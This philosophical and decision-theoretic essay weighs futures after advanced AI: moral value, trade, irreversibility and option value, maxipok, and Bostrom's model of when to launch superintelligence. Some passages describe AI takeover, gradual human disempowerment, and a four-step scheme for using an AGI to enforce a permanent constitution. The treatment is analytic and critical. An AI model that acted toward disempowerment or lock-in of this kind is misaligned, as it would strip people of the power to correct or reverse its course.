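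If common-sense utopia scores too low to count as mostly great, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people would probably prefer the guarantee, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. This intuition matters more than usual because they define value by comparing gambles. If someone still prefers the guaranteed utopia after careful thought, it must be worth more than 0.54 on that person's view.

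They can reply that the preference has other sources. One is reluctance to gamble with other people's lives, but many of us would still hope for the guaranteed utopia even if nobody had to choose and a natural process settled the outcome. Another possible source is our inability to grasp how much larger 20 billion galaxies are than one solar system, and no thought experiment easily removes that.

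Someone unsure which moral view is right could average the scores that each view gives. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, a person is equally confident in three views. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view that sets no limit on how good a world can be, and 0.8 on each of the two that do. The average is 0.53, so the 60–40 gamble comes out ahead by about 0.01. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is arbitrary. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have led people to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about familiar things, which seems absurd.

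Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two policies, and which one scores higher depends on the method used to weigh different ethical views. A cautious policy has a 90% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If all the views agree about the stakes between extinction and the best future, the cautious policy scores much higher. If we adjust for how widely each view's scores vary, it is only slightly ahead. If we compare the views in pairs and ask what each pair agrees on, the ambitious policy scores much higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion from this. Until someone justifies one of the methods, a person who is unsure about ethics has no clear reason to prefer the ambitious policy.

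### Whether people could agree on the target, or trade their way to it

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would similarly aim at the best future.

For agreement to keep an abundant world from falling short, most people with power would have to find the right moral view and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring this about, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so alien that people would ignore it or choose not to learn it. If there aren't, even two committed hedonists might never agree on which of countless possible experiences was best.

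The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are encouraging, but modern values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, which AI could replace. Progress has also depended heavily on mistreated people campaigning for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

Great wealth might lead even selfish people to give more, once they run out of things they want to buy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes could earn. And some selfish wants may have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival does.

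They put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom could create minds that were both blissful and wise. Trade works less well between people who want the same resources for different purposes. Two believers who each want the universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So people with easygoing values would probably gain a lot from trade, but those with fussy values might still lose most of what they care about.

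Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the future falls only 2% short of the best possible value, but if bad counts 100 times as much, the future's total value is negative. Trade could also fail if only a few people held power, because there might be nobody left with the right values to bargain. Lock-in could then make the loss permanent.

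MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. Nobody has derived this range from a model, and a reader who finds trade more promising, or the total view less plausible, could reasonably give a much higher estimate.

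### Describing flourishing without a single number

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to judge a world by one number. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes judging institutions, investments and AI systems by how much they add to people's lasting ability to flourish, across dimensions such as health, agency, security, relationships and meaning. Ruan would use prices, profits and GDP only as partial signals of progress, because they could stray far from what benefits people once machines do most of the work. An economy could produce more while people became lonelier, and an AI could satisfy wants that it had created. A companion framework, which Ruan developed with Teubner and Bremen in 2026, provides indicators for the dimensions and compares gains in flourishing with the resources invested.

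In Ruan's theory, gains on one dimension can't make up for falling below a critical threshold on another. The worlds in the earlier table show how this differs from multiplying the scores. With a threshold of 0.3 on every dimension, the world with nine perfect scores and one of 0.1 fails, while the world with ten scores of 0.8 passes, although its product is only 0.11. Thresholds like these make a grave failure decisive without heavily penalizing a world for many small imperfections.

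A profile often can't rank two worlds that both pass. If one is healthier and the other freer, someone has to decide how much health is worth how much freedom, and calculating the expected value of a gamble requires an exact answer. Ruan leaves formulas and calibration for later, and wants people to decide openly beforehand which dimensions and thresholds to use and who counts as a beneficiary. The theory currently covers only people and the planet, so a society could do well on every dimension even if the digital minds it owned were miserable. Ruan would revise the theory if there were credible evidence that AI systems can be conscious.

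## How to weigh outcomes that cannot be undone

A world that falls well short of its potential can still improve if its people can change it. A shortfall that nobody can ever correct is much worse. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a transformation therefore needs to know which losses would be permanent, and how much extra weight permanence deserves.

Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm often occur together, but either can occur alone. The Black Death was a catastrophe that killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two centuries. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. The rest are probably gone forever, but few people would call that a catastrophe. Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whether we are asking about persons or a civilisation, since Europe's recovery did not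 bring back the people who died of plague.

### Extinction, disempowerment and lock-in

Extinction is permanent because it leaves nobody to reverse it. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill doubts that it would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation above 50%. If none did, he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle here. With both chances at 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less in the long run than people usually assume. These figures are guesses, and they don't make the deaths themselves any less bad. An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilisation, run by the AI, so anyone who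 calls it a long-run loss has to argue that this civilisation would be worse than ours.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that might involve no violence. As in the worry about Barnett's peaceful takeover, people lose bargaining power once AI does the work. Governments no longer need them as taxpayers and soldiers, companies no longer need them as workers, and institutions that still rely on people lose ground to competitors that don't. Each change makes the others easier. Companies that earn money without workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can get voters used to those laws. The loss would be permanent because people would have lost the means of reversing it. Strikes have no effect when nobody needs the workers, and votes matter only if someone carries out the result.

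Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse, when people also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology that opens a door, while people decide whether to walk through. He adds that beliefs can change outcomes, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Expecting superintelligence could likewise cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone had built it.

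The resistance that Jedlička expects makes a smooth, unopposed loss of human power less likely. But people might still be unable to recover late in the process, because resisting requires bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues think they would have lost by then. For example, a strike might work in the first years of automation and fail twenty years later.

Lock-in is harder to define, because a ruler who could change a society but never will has fixed it just as firmly as one who can't. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. As Forethought summarises the argument, a dominant power could use it to preserve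 a constitution indefinitely:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it authority over the machines that serve as army and police.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted.

The last step would be like summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution.

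Past regimes lost control because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, inventions upset the balance of power and rivals invaded. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could stop all of these. Rulers could live indefinitely, or design citizens who approve of them, and eventually there might be nothing important left to invent. A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If it were sure of ten years in power, it could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the last chance to prevent a permanent regime could pass before the technology to make one permanent exists.

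The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". But a billion years is long enough to lose almost everything that people now care about. A better reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent is that an AGI that keeps learning may come to interpret its constitution differently, and the stored original might be unable to apply it to a world its makers never imagined.

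### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution even from someone who doesn't mind risk: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A country that preserves a wild valley this year can still build on it next year, when it may know more about how much the valley is worth, but a country that builds on it now can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a planner should count the loss of the option to decide later as a cost of building. Henry showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. The *option value* is what the planner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known.

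The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody could withdraw after launch. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and launching it is worth +100, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous and launching it is worth −200. Waiting shrinks every later payoff by a tenth.

| Choice | If safe (70%) | If dangerous (30%) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +100 | −200 | 70 − 60 = +10 | −200 |
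| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | +90 | 0 | 0.7 × 90 = +63 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, launch anyway | +90 | −180 | 63 − 54 = +9 | −180 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching now has a positive expected value of 10 points, so a planner who compared it only with never launching would launch, and would give up the 53 additional points expected from waiting and learning the truth. Waiting is worth 63 points if the planner learns the truth and 9 if they learn nothing, so the option value is 63 − 9 = 54. If the planner is certain to learn nothing, launching now is better by one point. If *q* is the chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 9 + 54*q*, which exceeds 10 when *q* is above about 2%.

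That threshold is so low partly because waiting shrinks the disaster as well as the benefit. If waiting shrank only the benefit, waiting and learning nothing would be worth 3, and the chance of learning would have to be above about 12%. The information does not have to be perfect. A test that passed every safe system but also half the dangerous ones would make waiting worth 63 − 27 = 36.

The decision depends heavily on whether anyone would learn much by waiting. Amodei expects researchers to learn a lot from another year or two with today's models. Yudkowsky and Soares think studying weak systems reveals little about a superintelligence, but they don't favor launching now, because they put the chance of disaster far above 30%. Once the chance of disaster is above one third, launching now has a negative expected value, so holding back is better even if nobody learns anything.

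Waiting can also be dangerous. A less careful developer might launch first, or there might be a war or an engineered plague that AI would have prevented. Suppose the delay carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −200. Waiting for certain knowledge is then worth 0.9 × 63 − 20 = 36.7, which is still better than launching now. But if knowledge is not certain, waiting is better only when the chance of learning the truth is above about 45%, compared with 2% without the risk of disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 20%, launching now is better even when waiting would certainly reveal the truth. A careful developer that pauses alone may also increase this danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn of a race in which developers neglect safety to reach superintelligence first, and such a pause could let less careful developers win. Bostrom's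 2026 model of timing includes another harm of waiting, the deaths of people now alive.

### Rules for cautious choices

Expected value works best when people have decent estimates and face many gambles, as insurers do, because good and bad luck then tend to even out. A civilisation that launches an irreversible superintelligence gambles only once, and its estimates are poor. In the table, launching now has a higher expected value than never launching if the chance of disaster is 30%, but not if it is 34%, and nobody can measure the risk from AI that precisely. Defenders of the rule can answer that people who refuse to estimate probabilities still act as if they had, without checking whether their guesses make sense.

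*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, so it needs no probabilities. In the table, it rules out launching now and ranks waiting for the truth equal with never launching. The rule is attractive for someone who already has enough and could lose everything, but the ranking would be the same if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin could never cross a street. Maximin also fails if every option could end in extinction, as every real option could. Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that we ought then to start partying as if there were no tomorrow, because maximin would favor whatever is best on the assumption that we are doomed.

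Milder rules give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest, but they can rank extinction above survival. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a long happy future worth +100 and a 30% chance of leading to a long miserable one worth −100. Its expected value is +40, which is better than extinction at 0. One cautious rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. Under this rule, survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew finds that rules sensitive to risk don't guarantee that preventing extinction is the best course, even when it has the highest expected value. Whether caution supports preventing extinction depends on which outcome a person fears most.

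The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend maximin by limiting its use. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from John Rawls. People should follow maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched threats. This version permits ordinary risks such as crossing the street. It fits AI fairly well for someone who is healthy and comfortable, but badly for a patient with a fatal disease that AI might cure, who cares enormously about the possible gain and has no acceptable minimum to fall back on. People also disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is realistic, and the rule can't settle that.

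In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats the two kinds of harm separately. When harm may be irreversible and people may later learn more, he would pay extra to keep options open, as Arrow and Fisher recommend. For catastrophic risks, he would focus closely on the worst case, especially when nobody can assign probabilities, while still counting what the precautions cost. Figures can sometimes show how much flexibility is worth. In the table, for example, someone who was sure to learn the truth should wait even if the delay destroyed up to 86% of the benefit. Without such figures, officials following Sunstein's advice must decide for themselves how much extra to pay, and two sensible officials could choose very different amounts.

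Sunstein's main complaint about stronger precautionary principles is that they forbid everything. Strict drug testing protects some patients from harmful drugs and leaves others to die before a good drug is approved. Supporters of rapid AI development argue the same way about AI. If precaution forbids a technology that might kill people, it also forbids refusing one that would save them, and the dead can't benefit from a later change of policy. This argument defeats a rule that counts the risks on only one side, but it doesn't show that delaying and proceeding are equally risky. A government that delays AI this year can still permit it next year, whereas nobody could recall a hostile superintelligence, which could do irreversible harm to everyone.

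The most demanding advice comes from Hans Jonas, who argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss. He reasons that modern technology brings changes so large that they leave little room for correction, and that people recognise an evil more easily than a good. More fundamentally, he thinks nobody may gamble with the whole existence of humanity, because future people can't consent and there is a duty to ensure that they exist. He allows leaders to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but never to gain a supreme good, since humanity can survive without one. This contradicts the view that a transformed future is good whatever the risk.

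Jonas's advice works best when there is only one forecast of doom. With AI there may be two, because some people predict that AI will kill everyone and others predict that civilisation will destroy itself unless AI helps prevent it. His exception for averting a supreme evil would then permit the gamble he meant to forbid. The rule also favours the most frightening forecast unless someone first checks which forecasts are plausible. Jonas thought it would be unfair to mock people whose warnings had prevented the harm they predicted. He was right that a warning wasn't necessarily foolish just because the disaster didn't happen, but bad forecasters can use the same excuse.

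### Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. With very advanced technology, the reachable universe could support an enormous population of happy people, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. Bostrom estimates that delaying the settlement of our local supercluster prevents about 10³⁸ potential lives per century, or 10²⁹ per second, if those people live as computer simulations.

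Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should maximise safety instead of speed. Galaxies will last for billions of years. If they stay usable for one billion, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time, so a utilitarian should accept such a delay to cut the risk of permanently losing all of it by one percentage point. On a person-affecting view, which doesn't count the unborn, he argues only that a modified version of this conclusion holds.

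He later condensed the lesson into a rule called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the earlier table, maxipok favours waiting for the truth over launching now, but it doesn't necessarily favour never launching. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a ban that kept humanity from ever using advanced technology might be one.

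Tiny probabilities can be decisive when the number of lives at stake is huge. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom used a deliberately low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, based on a billion people living on Earth at a time for a billion years. On that figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Anyone with a far-fetched plan to protect the future could use this reasoning to argue for funding it instead of a hospital. An upper limit on value would prevent this, but it would create the problems with limits described earlier. Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if the threshold is one in a million, people would ignore each of 100,000 safety measures that cut the risk by one in ten million, although together they would cut it by one percentage point.

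The overall risk from AI may be 10% or more, so the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is stronger against claims about what one donor or researcher can achieve.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the numbers are too large. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), he objects that such calculations assume that an action now lowers the risk permanently. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. People who put this century's risk at 10% or 20% rarely explain why later centuries would be so much safer. Thorstad adds that future populations may be far smaller than the available resources could support.

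Suppose the risk of human extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to 5. The gain is also one century if the risk is 1% or 50%, because people who survive this century still face the same risk in the next. Thorstad draws this conclusion in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). On these assumptions, someone who thinks the risk is higher has no more reason to reduce it now.

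*Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* replies that advanced AI might permanently bring the risk of extinction close to zero. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity could expect about 10,000 more centuries after surviving the present danger, and removing this century's 20% risk would be worth about 2,000 centuries. Someone who gives that possibility only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should still value the reduction at about 200 centuries. The reply is strong if 10% is a reasonable estimate, but Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence that permanent safety is likely and not merely possible. Permanent safety would also require some institutions or defences to last almost indefinitely, so the enormous value of survival may depend on a good form of lock-in.

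### Futures that are neither acceptable nor lost

Maxipok compares futures only by whether they avoid catastrophe. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it.

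To see where the difference comes from, they split an action's effect in two:

(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

*P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which MacAskill calls Surviving, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, which he calls Flourishing. The subscript *x* stands for the action and *b* for a baseline of doing nothing useful. In this example, the action raises *P* by 0.01, which contributes 0.01 × 100 = +1, but lowers *K* from 100 to 95, which contributes 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, but Maxipok counts only the +1 from the higher chance of avoiding catastrophe.

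People could plausibly have to choose between risking extinction and risking a regime that nobody could remove. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if technology made it easy to destroy humanity, people might prefer to give some actor enough power to stabilise the world. That could prevent extinction but also create such a regime.

Ignoring the second part would be harmless if every future were either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. One reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation might gradually become close to ideal, but an immortal dictator might not care about what is good. Another reason is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Forethought calls this hypothetical best use "valorium", and a society that didn't use its resources this way would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

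The evidence about valorium is mixed. Perceived brightness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical quantities behind them, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would probably also choose ten years as good as their best moments over a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If so, they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their best moments. But evolution didn't select us for joy, so our best moments may be a poor guide to what is possible.

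Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up the universe. If those who make valorium hold 30% of the universe, the future has roughly 30% of its potential value. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

Maxipok's defenders can point out that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample doesn't refute. They could also argue that most permanent flaws would destroy at least 90% of the future's value, and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. The rule is also practical, since governments that will never agree on an ideal society may still agree that they don't want everyone to die.

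MacAskill and Assadi's proposals also avoid choosing an ideal society. They suggest that treaties on the rights of digital minds or on resources in space should lapse unless countries renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban anyone from claiming other star systems. These limits would give people time to learn before making a permanent choice, as waiting does in the table. They would work only if no government used that time to make itself impossible to remove.

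## What waiting costs the people alive now

People die while the world waits to learn more, and Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, from disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that could cure nearly all disease would save more people the sooner it came. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" put safety before speed for the sake of future lives. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he works out the best timing for people who already exist, without counting those future lives.

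### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who want to stop AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by not playing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it her disease will kill her. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on the risk, on how long and how well she would live afterwards, and on whether a better surgeon may turn up later.

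Bostrom's comparison of building AI to risky surgery is a fair reminder that refusing to build AI won't keep anyone alive indefinitely, but it makes the case for haste look stronger than it is. His patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. If she dies in surgery, her family survives, but a failed AI launch could kill families too.

Bostrom limits his analysis to a person-affecting view and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these matters are important but wants to deal with simpler questions first.

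He gets the figure of 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the risk that launching kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

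(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general form allows for differences in how good life is as well as how long. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly death rate *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

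*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀).

If later life were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. But the limit depends heavily on medicine defeating ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% is the level of risk at which, in one very simple model, launching now and never launching give people the same average lifespan. Bostrom doesn't advise anyone to take that risk. A critic pointed out to him that the test treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second plan an atrocity, and the first may be worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the strength of this model. He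 added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. That seems right, but the model leaves out this difference because it counts only years of life.

The test also treats the worst outcome as immediate death. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each year as bad as a good year is good, the limit would be about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable.

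### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Suppose the risk, now called *p*, shrinks at a proportional rate *k* a year thanks to safety research. Waiting one more year then lowers the risk by about *k* × *p*. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ if we measure everything in units of a 1,400-year life. But during that year a share *m*₀ of people die, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *p* of living 1,400 years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

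*k*·*p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀·(1 − *p*),

so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, that is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(50/19.4)/0.1 ≈ 9.5 years to fall that far. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years. Waiting would raise the average to about 900, although 21% of them would die before the launch.

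Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule as a launch date. In his tables, "10% a year" means that the risk falls by a tenth of its current size each year, so *k* is about 0.105. The target is then 18.6% and the wait 9.4 years, as in his table. The table's wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year seems to be a mistake. It is the same as the wait for a starting risk of 80%, and the formula gives about 31 years.

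Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. In the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it halves each year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because the risk is soon low enough to launch. If the risk were 99% and never fell, the best choice would be never to launch.

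The basic model probably overstates how many people would die during a wait. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, regardless of age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, about 7% of people would die during a wait of nine and a half years, rather than the model's 21%. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait would be about 20 years, when the risk would have fallen to 7%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so on these assumptions the best wait is between 9.5 and 20 years.

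### Discounting and the value of extra years

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a year of life a century from now is worth only about a twentieth of a year today. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years, and the 40-year life people already have is worth about 23. The longer life is therefore less than twice as good, instead of 35 times as good.

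| Version of the model | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| And extra years add less and less | 61% | 8.4 years |

The waits are from Bostrom's tables, and the limits follow from his equations. A modest discount rate cuts the limit by more than half but changes the best wait by only a few years, because the waits depend mostly on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast people die.

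Better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%, even if later life would be thousands of times better than life today. Once later life is that much better, the decision depends on people's chance of surviving to enjoy it.

In the last row, ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom takes his figure for this effect from health economics studies, and it implies that a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would gamble on doubling their remaining years only if the chance of dying immediately were below 40%. Many healthy people would probably refuse the gamble even at 10%, and for them the wait should be longer than 8.4 years.

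### People with less to lose

These figures are averages, and people's interests differ widely. Under the basic rule with *k* = 0.1 and a risk that starts at 50%, a person with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, until the risk is below 14%. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, because any risk below 66% is low enough for her.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer one. He concludes that the argument holds for poor countries even though their populations are younger and could wait longer, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

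The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. If dying before about 70 is bad but dying later is no great loss, the young deserve priority, and they are the ones who should want to wait. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it because he thinks extra years in old age seem worth little mainly when people are ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

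Bostrom also denies that people have a weaker claim just because they have already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom thinks their claims are about equal. The example is convincing, but both patients would die at the same age without the drug. A risky AI launch could kill a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old at the same time, so the child would die 70 years younger.

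### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once someone has built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the system itself under tight restrictions and use it to help with their research. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then slower and slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

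The basic rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. For four months it falls at a rate of 70% a year, which brings it to 13%. Over the next year it falls by a quarter, to 10%. After that it falls by only 5% a year, and at that rate waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%, so people should launch after 16 months. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of his model, people should also speed up the earlier stage to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

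Developers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In one version, researchers run repeated tests, and a system with an 80% risk fails each test 80% of the time. Developers should launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, so they need a policy for responding to the results, not just a launch date. The tests are crude because systems with different risks can have similar pass rates, such as 90% for a system with a 10% risk and 80% for one with a 20% risk. They are also useless if the developers would launch regardless of the results.

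The case for a late pause fails if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that lessons from an AI weak enough to study safely won't apply to a dangerous one. Reaching advanced AI quickly would then only bring the danger closer. Amodei, unlike Bostrom, wants developers to slow down now, while they study today's models.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful companies or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because if those in charge were neither old nor ill, they would always have a personal reason to wait a little longer.

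He finds a pause least worrying when the leading developer uses up its lead, because that needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, less than the 16 months in the example above. A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or governments, which would bring more of the dangers he lists.

### Jones on growth and extinction

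The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but the main benefit of AI in his model is wealth. AI speeds up economic growth, and each year of using it carries the same small risk of extinction. A planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing decides how many years to use it. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

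A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, so the planner should stop when a year of life becomes worth more than ten times a year's consumption.

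If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich if they survive, but the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Two planners who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by about 35 years on when to stop, because they disagree about how much rich people benefit from getting richer.

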